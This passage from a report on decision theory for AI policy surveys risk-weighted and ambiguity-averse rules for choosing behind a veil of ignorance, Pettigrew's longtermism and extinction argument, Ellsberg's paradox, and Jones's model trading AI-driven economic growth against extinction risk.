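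She finds it in how we decide for people we don't know well. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose heat for yourself. Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, because you don't know that he would accept the risk. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you could choose heat for him.

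Buchak derives the Risk Principle from cases like this: when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. If you don't know which flavour of ice cream someone likes, you can buy the one most people prefer. But in Buchak's view, knowing that most people would take a risk doesn't entitle you to impose it on someone who may belong to a sizable minority that wouldn't.

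Buchak argues that you owe people a justification whenever another choice would have left them better off, and a stronger one if they end up badly off. If the heat causes intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse, so she rejects risk neutrality as the default. But you also owe a justification to someone who misses out on a cure, so she rejects maximin too.

Behind the veil, nobody knows anyone's actual attitude to risk, so everybody uses the cautious default risk function, which weights each group according to its rank. Buchak calls the result relative prioritarianism. It differs from the priority view described earlier, in which a benefit's moral weight depends on how well off the recipient is in absolute terms. On Buchak's view, raising someone's well-being from 40 to 50 counts for more if she is the worst-off person in her society than if she is the best-off.

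Buchak (2022) says in *Relative priority* that the rule treats people equally and doesn't make some matter more than others, because its ranking of outcomes stays the same when people swap places. She also defends the extra weight without the veil, arguing that a society's goodness is more closely connected to how its worse-off members fare than to how its better-off members do.

The argument also fits how people choose. In the British survey by Cooper and colleagues, most participants were more averse to inequality among others than to risk in their own lives. Buchak cites an earlier health study in which participants gave the worst off about five times as much weight as the best off, although most were much less cautious about their own health. If the social default is the most cautious reasonable attitude, most people will be bolder than the default in their own affairs.

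Still, the Risk Principle is stricter than the shoulder example can support. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that the principle forbids you to take a risk for someone even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they would object. Pettigrew would give cautious attitudes extra weight without letting them alone determine the choice. He also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone, since you do nothing wrong by booking a cautious friend a holiday that will be either good or wonderful.

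Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that attitudes to risk explain our intuitions about such cases at all. It seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if you don't know how they feel about gambling. They suggest that the intuitions instead reflect a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would explain the choice of ice, but it wouldn't give a general formula for weighing one group's gains against another's.

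Buchak doesn't put a number on the most cautious reasonable attitude. If it corresponded to a k of 1.5, the chooser would still recommend open release in the three-policy example. At 3 she would recommend staged release, and at 5 the moratorium. So an adviser who accepts the whole argument knows that the worse off deserve extra weight, but can't rank these policies until somebody specifies how much extra weight they get.

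### When everyone prefers the other policy

In that example, each policy's result for each group is certain. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) considers uncertain results. In the table below, which uses his figures, Cat and Dan both have the risk function r(p) = p², and the two states of the world are equally likely.

| Policy | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan | REU for Cat | REU for Dan | REU behind the veil |
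|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| 2 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 30 |

The chooser behind the veil has a one in four chance of each of being Cat in state 1, Dan in state 1, Cat in state 2 and Dan in state 2. Policy 2 gives her 24 for certain and an even chance of 28 more, which is worth 24 + 0.25 × 28 = 31. Policies 1 and 3 both give her 24, 32, 32 or 56, which is worth 30, so she recommends policy 2. But Cat and Dan, who share her attitude to risk and know who they are, both prefer policy 1.

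Another problem is that the chooser prefers policy 2 to policy 3, even though policy 3 is certain to produce a better distribution by Buchak's own method. Rated that way, policy 3 scores 32 in both states and policy 2 scores 31. The chooser has put four numbers into one list without recording which differences are between people and which are between states. Harsanyi's chooser avoids the problem because averaging over people and then over states gives the same result as averaging in the reverse order.

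Nebel considers two other ways to extend the rule. In the first, an adviser rates the distribution in each state and then applies the risk function to those ratings, which can still lead her to overrule a unanimous preference. In the second, she works out each person's prospects and then applies the rank weights, which can lead her to choose a policy that turns out worse in every state. He also shows that the conflict doesn't depend on the choice of p².

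Buchak's 2017 argument covers only policies whose results are certain. *Relative priority* also sets aside lotteries over distributions, because Buchak takes the evaluation of fixed distributions to be more fundamental. Nebel's cases therefore don't refute what she defends in those papers. But an adviser on AI policy rarely knows what a policy will do to each group, so the adviser would need to extend Buchak's rule to uncertain results, and Nebel's cases are a problem for that extension.

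A defender could instead reject the demand to follow unanimous preferences, as Pettigrew does, arguing that conflicts arise with any plausible decision rule once people are allowed different attitudes to risk. That argument doesn't help here, because Cat and Dan have the same attitude. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a better reply, using the Allais options. Suppose one policy gives Ann option A and Bob option D, and another gives Ann option B and Bob option C. If both have the usual Allais preferences, they both prefer the first policy. Yet both policies carry a 1 percent chance that one of them gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99 percent chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial planner has no reason to care which of them gets what.

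They conclude that if Buchak's rule describes rational preferences, then people's preferences about risk don't show what is best for them. That makes it easier to overrule Cat and Dan. It also removes one of the main reasons for an adviser to consult people's attitudes to risk.

### Whole lives and equal chances

The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different problem in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). In the Allais choices, each prize counts as a final outcome, but Buchak's rule applies to everything that matters to a person, and a prize is only one part of an uncertain life. They argue that once we include the rest of that life, the rule may no longer recommend the choices that made it attractive.

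Suppose someone with r(p) = p² chooses between a sure 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 3. On its own, the toss is worth 0.75 to her, so she declines it. If the rest of her life has an independent, even chance of adding 0 or 100, her whole life is worth 26 with the sure option and about 26.1 with the toss, so she takes the toss. Her risk function hasn't changed, but the toss now has little effect on where she ends up in the ranking of her possible lives.

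The chooser behind the veil already compares whole lives, so this objection doesn't change the calculation for the three policies. But it weakens the support the rule gets from small gambles, and it means an adviser can't simply infer someone's risk function from the bets they accept and apply it to the organisation of society.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticises the assumption that the parties have an equal chance of being anyone. To use it, the parties must know how many people will be in each social class under each principle they consider. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this about a principle such as maximising average utility, because the numbers depend on how people trade leisure against pay, what they know about each other's incomes and how well labour markets work.

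In a 2023 article, which Weithman quotes, Buchak imagines discovering that some arrangement always puts 60 percent of people in the upper class and 20 percent in each of two other classes. Knowing this wouldn't tempt anyone to favour themselves, so she sees no reason to hide it from the parties. Weithman replies that such regularities would depend on a particular society's culture, technology and distribution of power. Nobody could use principles based on these regularities to criticise those features, because the principles would take them for granted.

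This objection applies to using Buchak's rule for the basic structure of society, Rawls's subject. Weithman allows that the rule may suit narrower questions, such as how to share scarce medical resources, where facts about a particular society are clearly relevant. The choice between three AI policies looks more like those questions, provided the adviser knows the size of each group. If she doesn't, she needs a rule for unknown odds, such as the ambiguity-averse version of the veil that Chung attributes to Stefánsson.

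### Risk aversion and human extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve it. Longtermists usually argue from expected utility. Efforts to prevent extinction have only a tiny chance of making a difference, but the future they might save is enormous.

His model has four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

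| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing or support one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises the probability of extinction by the same amount. In expected utility, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life. The gift also makes the miserable future more likely, but it adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy one.

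Pettigrew finds that the ranking reverses for a donor whose risk function is pᵏ, with k at about 1.5 or above. A donor with k at 1.5 isn't extremely cautious, since she values a coin toss between 100 and nothing at about 35. But her risk function drastically reduces the weight of small chances of improvement. Pettigrew's figures imply that the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while that of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has almost five times the weight of the happy one, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last.

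This first argument applies only to risk-averse donors. It assumes that Buchak's rule is correct and that, in moral decisions, people should combine their own attitude to risk with an impartial measure of goodness. The second argument extends the conclusion to everyone by using the risk attitudes of the people affected instead of the donor's. Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to ask them. He thinks she should turn back, because the more cautious members of a group deserve extra weight when a decision could seriously harm them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a bold donor should choose cautiously on their behalf.

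Pettigrew says many readers will take the conclusion as a reason to reject the longtermist's account of value. He is undecided himself, and he doesn't urge anyone to act on the conclusion.

The ranking depends heavily on the utilities, especially the assumption that the worst life is as bad as the best is good. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, without making the miserable one any worse, a donor with a k of 1.5 would switch back to preventing extinction. Changing the initial probability of extinction does not affect the ranking.

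The result also depends on the shape of the risk function near zero, and Pettigrew tests only powers of p. Someone with the risk function r(p) = 0.41p + 0.59p² also values the coin toss at about 35, but gives the happy future a weight of about 4 in a million, more than twenty times the weight of the miserable one. She would support the Happy Future Fund, according to a calculation made for this report with Pettigrew's figures. So two people who are equally cautious about a coin toss can disagree about whether to hasten extinction.

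This creates a difficulty for the second argument. As an illustration, Pettigrew combines a population's attitudes by taking a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose 95 percent of the weight goes to people with a k of 1.5 and 5 percent to people who are neutral about risk. For a chance as small as 1 in 100,000, the risk-neutral people contribute most of the average, and the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead. The argument therefore works only if the population has almost no risk-neutral members or if we combine their attitudes differently.

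Another reason Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the appeal to other people's attitudes is that our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. They imagine a prospective parent who could have a child now or later. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be sure of a satisfactory life, and would grow up bold. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice. Pettigrew could answer that the problem disappears if every possible population is cautious, but he would then need evidence about the temperament of people who may live millions of years from now.

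Their other reply also applies to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Someone who fears a long and miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. At any level of risk aversion, reducing the chance of misery by making happy or mediocre futures more likely is better than reducing it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Hastening extinction might even increase the danger. Extinction probably couldn't be voluntary, since people want children, and a violent attempt could leave survivors in the kind of world the donor feared.

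Pettigrew's tests support part of this. He supposes both charities also spend money to make the better futures more likely relative to the miserable one. When k is 1.5, even a modest improvement puts the Happy Future Fund ahead. When k is 2, the Quiet End Foundation still wins even if the odds of the happy future against the miserable one rise eighteenfold.

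## Choosing for everyone when the odds are unknown

Pettigrew gave his donor a probability for every future, down to 1 in 10 million for the worst one. Governments often have far less information. In spring 2009, a new strain of H1N1 influenza caused a pandemic, and the British government had to decide whether to buy enough antiviral drugs and vaccine for the whole population or keep only a limited supply. Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty*, put the cost of the larger programme at £1.2 billion, or 1 percent of that year's health budget. Whether it was worth the money depended on how the virus would behave, which was hard to predict because no earlier strain had contained the same combination of genes. Voorhoeve, in *Policy Evaluation under Severe Uncertainty*, describes a similar difficulty in climate policy, where forecasts depend on equations and parameters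 that scientists know only imperfectly.

Expected utility theory and Buchak's rule both require a single probability for each outcome. Neither distinguishes a probability based on a century of records from a guess. Many people think the difference matters, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a simple way to show that they do.

### Ellsberg's three colours

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asks the reader to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. The reader chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

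| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answers are I over II and IV over III. Suppose a person who gives these answers assigns probabilities R, B and Y to red, black and yellow. Choosing I over II means R is greater than B. Choosing IV over III means B + Y is greater than R + Y, so B is greater than R. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

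As with the two urns described earlier, neither curvature nor a fixed way of weighting probabilities, such as Buchak's, can explain the answers. The two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, which is constant within each pair. Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory of subjective probability, required that such a column not affect the choice, a rule known as the sure-thing principle. The Allais choices also violate it, but in that case the chooser knows all the odds.

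Bet I wins with a probability of exactly one third, and bet IV with two thirds. Bet II could win with any probability from zero to two thirds, and bet III with any probability from one third to one. So people who give the usual answers choose the bet with known odds both times. Ellsberg called what they avoid "ambiguity", which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts.

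He tried such questions on some leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson said he would obey the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage gave answers that violated his own principle and, after thinking them over, wanted to keep them.

### Who avoids ambiguity, and when

Ellsberg described his evidence as gathered "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but noted that the economist John Chipman had already run a very similar experiment, whose results favoured Ellsberg's view. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, cites surveys of such experiments showing that a large share of students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives prefer known odds. In two experiments, Miao and Zhong (2023) found that people's attitudes to different kinds of uncertainty are substantially linked, including attitudes to ambiguous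 bets and to the corresponding two-stage gambles with known odds. Some of the apparent dislike of unknown odds may therefore be a more general dislike of complicated gambles.

The preference has limits. Ellsberg reports that many people would still bet on red if he removed one red ball, but would switch once the known odds became bad enough. He also found a minority who chose II over I and III over IV, and so sought ambiguity. Studies usually find ambiguity aversion when people bet on gains at moderate odds. *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* reports that people are often indifferent to ambiguity or prefer it when they face losses or long odds. Anyone who wants to derive a social attitude to ambiguity from people's bets would have to account for these differences, because many policies involve small chances and losses.

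Suspicion may explain some of the aversion to unknown odds. Peres cites experiments by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve in which the aversion weakened as participants were assured that a random process, free of human interference, would determine the outcome. Avoiding the unknown colours is sensible if you suspect that the experimenter filled the urn to cheat you, but this reason doesn't apply when the unknown odds concern a virus, which has no motive to cheat.

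### Rules for unknown odds

Maximin can't explain the usual answers, because all four bets have the same worst outcome, $0. The Hurwicz criterion gives the best outcome a weight h between 0 and 1, which measures optimism, and gives the worst outcome the remaining weight. It can't explain the answers either, because the bets also have the same best outcome, $100. A rule that explains them has to use the partial information about the urn.

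Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, call it the most popular model of ambiguity. The chooser specifies a set C of admissible probability assignments, works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and ranks the options by the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

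For Ellsberg's urn, C contains every possible division of the 60 balls. If we treat dollars as utility, bet I is worth 33.3 whatever the division. Bet II is worth 0, because all 60 balls might be yellow. Bet III is worth 33.3, because they might all be black, and bet IV is worth 66.7. The chooser therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, as most people do. The chooser evaluates bets II and III with different probabilities, which is why no single assignment of probabilities could produce the same choices.

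Hurwicz's idea also works if we apply it to expected utilities instead of outcomes:

V(f) = (1 − h) × (lowest expected utility) + h × (highest expected utility)

This rule requires both the set C and the number h. In the urn example, an h below one half produces the usual answers, and an h above one half produces those of Ellsberg's minority. Ellsberg's proposal is similar, but it mixes the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under the chooser's best estimate. The weight on the best estimate is her confidence in it.

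Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth model in 2005. Their chooser doesn't look only at the extremes. She gives each probability assignment P a weight μ(P), according to how likely she thinks it is to be correct, and calculates

V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(f)])

If the function φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility. If φ bends downwards, as a square root does, low expected utilities count for more and the chooser is averse to ambiguity. The model needs both the weights μ and the curve φ. In the table below, the smooth model uses the square root for φ and treats the 60 balls as equally likely to be all black or all yellow. The figures are the sure amounts that the chooser would find as good as each option.

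| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Mixture with h = 0.25 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Smooth model | 33.3 | 16.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |

### The three policies with groups of unknown size

In the earlier example of open release, staged release and a moratorium, the chooser behind the veil had a one in five chance of joining each of five equal groups. Suppose the adviser still knows how each group would fare but doesn't know how many people would be in group 1, which does worst under both kinds of release. Group 1's share of the population, and so the chance of landing in it, is between 10 percent and b. The other four groups share the rest equally. The following results are this report's own calculation.

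If the share is q, the average utility is 82.5 − 62.5q under open release, 65 − 25q under staged release and 45 under the moratorium. A larger q lowers the first two averages, so maxmin expected utility evaluates them at q = b.

| Largest possible share in group 1 (b) | Open release | Staged release | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| 40% | 57.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 60% | 45 | 50 | 45 |
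| 90% | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45 |

Open release ranks first if b is below about 47 percent, staged release from there to 80 percent, and the moratorium above that. A follower of maximin would recommend the moratorium in every row. Someone who uses this rule is much less cautious, and would recommend it only if she believed that more than four fifths of the population might be in the worst group.

The other rules are less cautious. Averaging the lowest and highest expected utilities ranks open release first until b reaches about 83 percent, and never ranks the moratorium first. An adviser who uses the smooth model, thinks shares of 10 and 60 percent are equally likely, and takes φ to be the logarithm would value open release at 58.6 and staged release at 55.9. Maxmin expected utility with b at 60 percent instead ranks staged release above open release.

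Both kinds of release in this example do worst at the same value of q, so someone who believed that q was equal to b would make the same recommendations as someone averse to ambiguity. The difference between them appears when policies have different worst cases, as the earlier bets on rain and dry weather did. Suppose policy X gives country dwellers 80 and city dwellers 20, policy Y does the reverse, and policy Z gives everyone 45. The share of country dwellers is between 20 and 80 percent. X and Y each have a lowest possible average of 32, so an adviser who uses maxmin expected utility recommends Z. Yet the adviser knows that, whatever the share is, either X or Y has an average of at least 50.

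If b could be as high as 100 percent, and the same were true of every other group, the lowest expected utility would be the utility of the worst-off group, and the rule would become maximin. Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, start from this case. Their observer knows nothing about who she will be, so she admits every probability distribution over the n members of society. From axioms about how she should choose, they derive the formula

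V(y) = θ × minᵢ Vᵢ(y) + (1 − θ) × (1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ(y)

where Vᵢ(y) is person i's utility under policy y. Harsanyi's average is the case where θ is 0, and Rawls's criterion is the case where θ is 1. Gajdos and Kandil argue that Harsanyi turned ignorance into equal chances by assuming a neutral attitude to uncertainty, and that Rawls assumed an extreme aversion to it. Neither attitude follows from impartiality, so they conclude that impartiality can't settle the dispute. They favour a θ strictly between 0 and 1.

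With the figures in the policy table, and equal groups again, open release ranks first if θ is below one third, staged release if θ is between one third and three quarters, and the moratorium if θ is higher. But the theorem first rescales utilities to make them comparable, so that everyone's best alternative counts as 1 and their worst as 0. If the three policies were the only alternatives, staged release would then rank first once θ passed about 0.2, and the moratorium would never rank first, because it is the worst policy for four of the five groups. The rescaling also makes group 2's range of 5 points count as much as group 5's range of 75, which discards information if the adviser already has a common scale.

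### Does dislike of ambiguity support equality?

Stefánsson uses ambiguity differently to reach a view about distribution. Harsanyi and Buchak give the chooser exact chances of being each person, and Rawls gives her none. Stefánsson's chooser has beliefs about those chances but isn't sure which set is correct. He borrows Buchak's Risk Principle, under which she should be as cautious as is reasonable when choosing for strangers. If ambiguity aversion is a reasonable form of risk aversion, she should be ambiguity averse too.

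He defends this last step with two coins. You know the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. You would probably say that each has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but many people would pay more for a bet on the first. Economists call someone risk-averse about money if, for the same average amount, she prefers less spread in what she might get. Your chance of winning is one half with the first coin and either zero or one with the second, so someone who prefers the first is averse to spread in her *chances*.

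To represent this preference, Stefánsson lets the value of an outcome depend on how likely it was. If D is a distribution in which a share αᵢ of the population belongs to group i, its value behind the veil is

V(D) = Σᵢ αᵢ u(i, D)

where u(i, D) is the value of being in group i when the whole distribution is D. Suppose that once we know the outcome, the earlier chances no longer matter. If a patient dies of kidney failure, for example, it would make no difference whether he had a fair chance of getting the hospital's only kidney. Stefánsson calls this principle Chance Neutrality. It reduces u(i, D) to u(i), and the formula becomes average utilitarianism.

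Someone who prefers to bet on the fair coin can't accept Chance Neutrality. She expects to win half the time with either coin, so if she prefers the fair one, she must think either that winning is better when she might have lost, or that losing is less bad when she might have won. Stefánsson proves more generally that, given his other assumptions, anyone who accepts Chance Neutrality is indifferent to ambiguity. The same reasoning excludes prioritarianism, which also values each person's position independently of anyone else's.

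If the chooser behind the veil is averse to ambiguity, the value of a person's position depends on how everyone else is doing. Stefánsson calls the resulting theory Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism and regards it as a form of egalitarianism. In his example, belonging to a well-off group has a utility of 9 when we ignore the distribution, but contributes only 3 when half the population is worse off.

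The argument that the theory is sensitive to distribution is stronger than the argument that it favours equality. If the coins represent societies, half the people in the first are certain to have excellent lives and the other half are certain to have lives barely worth living. The second is a gamble between a society where everyone has an excellent life and one where nobody does. The ambiguity-averse chooser prefers the first, even though only the second is certain to be equal. The egalitarian in the earlier example, who wanted Ann and Bob to end up equally well off whichever way the coin landed, would choose the second. Stefánsson also assumes that the chooser is risk-averse in general, and the preference for equality has to come from that assumption. Aversion to ambiguity removes the support that the veil gave to utilitarianism, but it doesn't make the chooser an egalitarian on its own.

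Rowe and Voorhoeve separate concern about inequality from concern about uncertainty. On their view, an egalitarian may also be averse to uncertainty, and should try both to reduce inequality and to limit the burden that severe uncertainty places on people. If the person with the worst prospects also faces the least-known odds, giving her a well-tested treatment serves both aims. In the case of the two societies, the aims conflict, and somebody has to decide how much each should count.

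Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, doubts that an impartial adviser can be averse to ambiguity. He requires her to be indifferent when people swap places, and to rank one policy at least as high as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world. He also requires a weak form of benevolence, which makes her responsive to what is good for each individual but still lets her care about equality. He proves that an adviser who meets these conditions must be neutral towards uncertainty, and that uncertainty must affect the value of every individual's prospects in the same way.

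A simple case, which isn't Bradley's, shows how such requirements can conflict. A hospital has one dose of a drug for two patients, Ann and Bob. It will draw a ball from an urn and give the drug to Ann if the ball is red and to Bob if it is white. It can use an urn with 50 red and 50 white balls or one with an unknown mix of the two. If both patients are averse to ambiguity, both prefer the known urn, just as many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour they are betting on. Benevolence therefore favours the known urn. But exactly one patient will get the drug whichever urn the hospital uses, so an impartial adviser who looks at outcomes has no reason to prefer either urn.

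Stefánsson's chooser avoids the contradiction because she ignores the attitudes of the people in the distributions she ranks. She has an even chance of getting the drug under both policies, so she is indifferent, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the same policy. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, whom Stefánsson cites, takes the related position that people may be averse to ambiguity in their own affairs but should not be when making social evaluations. Bradley leaves open whether to accept neutrality or give up one of the conditions that lead to it.

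### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that nobody should be averse to ambiguity, even in private bets. They count a choice as rational if the chooser wouldn't regret it once its implications were explained, and they think the implications of Ellsberg's choices should embarrass anyone. Their examples involve decisions made in stages. The figures below adapt these examples to a $100 prize.

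Suppose yellow pays $100 in any case, and you must decide whether red or black will pay too. If you follow maxmin expected utility, you choose black, since "black or yellow" is worth 66.7 and "red or yellow" only 33.3. Now suppose you learn whether the ball is yellow before you choose. If it isn't, the 30 red balls are left with anything from 0 to 60 black ones. The probability of red is then at least one third, while the probability of black could be zero, so you choose red. You therefore know in advance that you will abandon your plan to choose black if the ball isn't yellow.

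If you overlook this, you might pay a small fee to hear about yellow before choosing, intending to choose black. You would end up with "red or yellow" minus the fee, when you could have had the same bet for nothing. If you foresee it, you will refuse the information, and in this example you would pay up to $33 not to hear it. An adviser on a new technology who reasoned this way would turn down a free safety test because she expected to dislike her later recommendation.

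You could also resolve to stick to your plans, but then your decisions can depend on money you have already spent. Suppose you must buy the right to be paid on yellow beforehand. At a price of $30 you buy it, because "black or yellow" is worth 36.7 after the price, compared with 33.3 for a bet on red alone. When you hear that the ball isn't yellow, you choose black, as planned. At $40 you don't buy the right, and when you hear the same news you choose red, even though the two situations now differ only in a past payment.

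Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a good habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet on unknown odds may have manipulated them, so it makes sense to be wary. The experiments that Peres cites fit this explanation, since assurances about the random process reduced people's aversion to unknown odds without removing it.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that a rational person can accept these drawbacks. Nobody can fully have three desirable things at once: freedom to hold any attitude to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that we always want to carry out. He agrees that it is irrational to pay for a worse version of a bet you could have had for free. But someone who foresees her own change of mind and refuses the information is giving up knowledge so that she can keep to her plan.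 If she could bind herself to a plan in advance, information would never make her worse off, because she could always bind herself to ignore it. He says that whether to feel embarrassed is a matter of taste.

That reply works better for someone deciding for herself than for a public adviser. A person who has thought about her preferences may be entitled to keep them, but an adviser who refuses to look at evidence has to justify the refusal to people who may not share her attitude. The adviser's institution might solve the problem by committing in advance, for instance by publishing what it will recommend after each possible test result, but it would then have to follow a plan that the adviser no longer considered best.

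Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts much of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism but doesn't conclude that we should always act on a single probability. He starts from an approach they explicitly exclude from that criticism, in which one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every reasonable probability, and otherwise the two are left unranked. To choose among unranked options, Nehring asks which choice is robust, meaning that it doesn't rely on an arbitrary estimate.

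Nehring's example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods, each of whom rewards only his own followers. Any one faith might look attractive, because its promised reward is large and nobody can rule it out. But the evidence for every god is equally thin, so picking one faith arbitrarily favours its god over the others. Choosing a faith at random would avoid the favouritism, but with more than 20 faiths it gives a lower expected utility than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. He concludes that the secular life is the robust choice. The argument depends on how many faiths are available, and he accepts that a robust choice between two options can change when a third is added. Most theorists consider that irrational, and it would give anyone who draws up an adviser's list of options some power over the result.

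The first step of his approach is less controversial, and it settles part of the choice among the three policies. Suppose group 1's share of the population could be anything from 10 to 60 percent. Staged release averages at least 50 throughout that range, so it is always better than the moratorium, and the adviser can reject the moratorium without deciding how she feels about ambiguity. She can't rank open and staged release this way, because open release has the higher average if the share is below about 47 percent and staged release does if the share is above that.

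## Trading economic growth against extinction: Jones's model

The example of choosing between open release, staged release and a moratorium used invented figures, and even the worst-off group in it survived. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that could make everyone much richer but could also kill everyone. Everyone in his model consumes the same amount and faces the same danger, so Harsanyi's average and Rawls's concern for the worst off rank its outcomes identically. Any disagreement must therefore come from attitudes to risk.

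### How long to run AI

A society can use a powerful AI for T years. Meanwhile consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a probability of about δ that everybody dies, so the chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount for ever. Death has a utility of zero. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

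EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It costs δ × u(c), the annual chance of losing everything. The society should stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption, so v is about 6 today. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10. AI should then run until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

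How long that takes depends on the curvature γ. Jones adds a constant ū to the usual utility curve to represent the value of being alive. If today's consumption counts as 1, then v(c) is ū + log c when γ is 1, and ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is higher. To match today's value of 6, ū must be 6, 7 and 6.5 for γ of 1, 2 and 3. If γ is 1, log c must rise by 4 for v(c) to reach 10, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. If γ is 2, v(c) reaches 10 when 7c − 1 = 10, which takes a 57 percent increase in consumption.

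| γ | Years of AI if δ is 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk | Years of AI if δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

When δ is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never start.

Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that his work assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. Someone who doubts this can lower δ, but doing so raises the total risk worth taking. With δ at half a percent a year and γ at 1, the optimum under the same formula is to run AI for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

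### Why curvature matters so much

When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. Today's utility is 6 on all three curves. With γ at 2, ū is 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise utility by only a sixth. With γ at 3, it would raise utility by a twelfth. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and the 55-fold increase in consumption raises it from 6 to 10.

Jones also considers a one-time choice about whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year in one scenario and immediately becomes infinite in the other, an extreme version of what technologists call a singularity. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each scenario, first with mortality unchanged at 1 percent a year and then with AI cutting it to half a percent.

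| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes γ is above 1.

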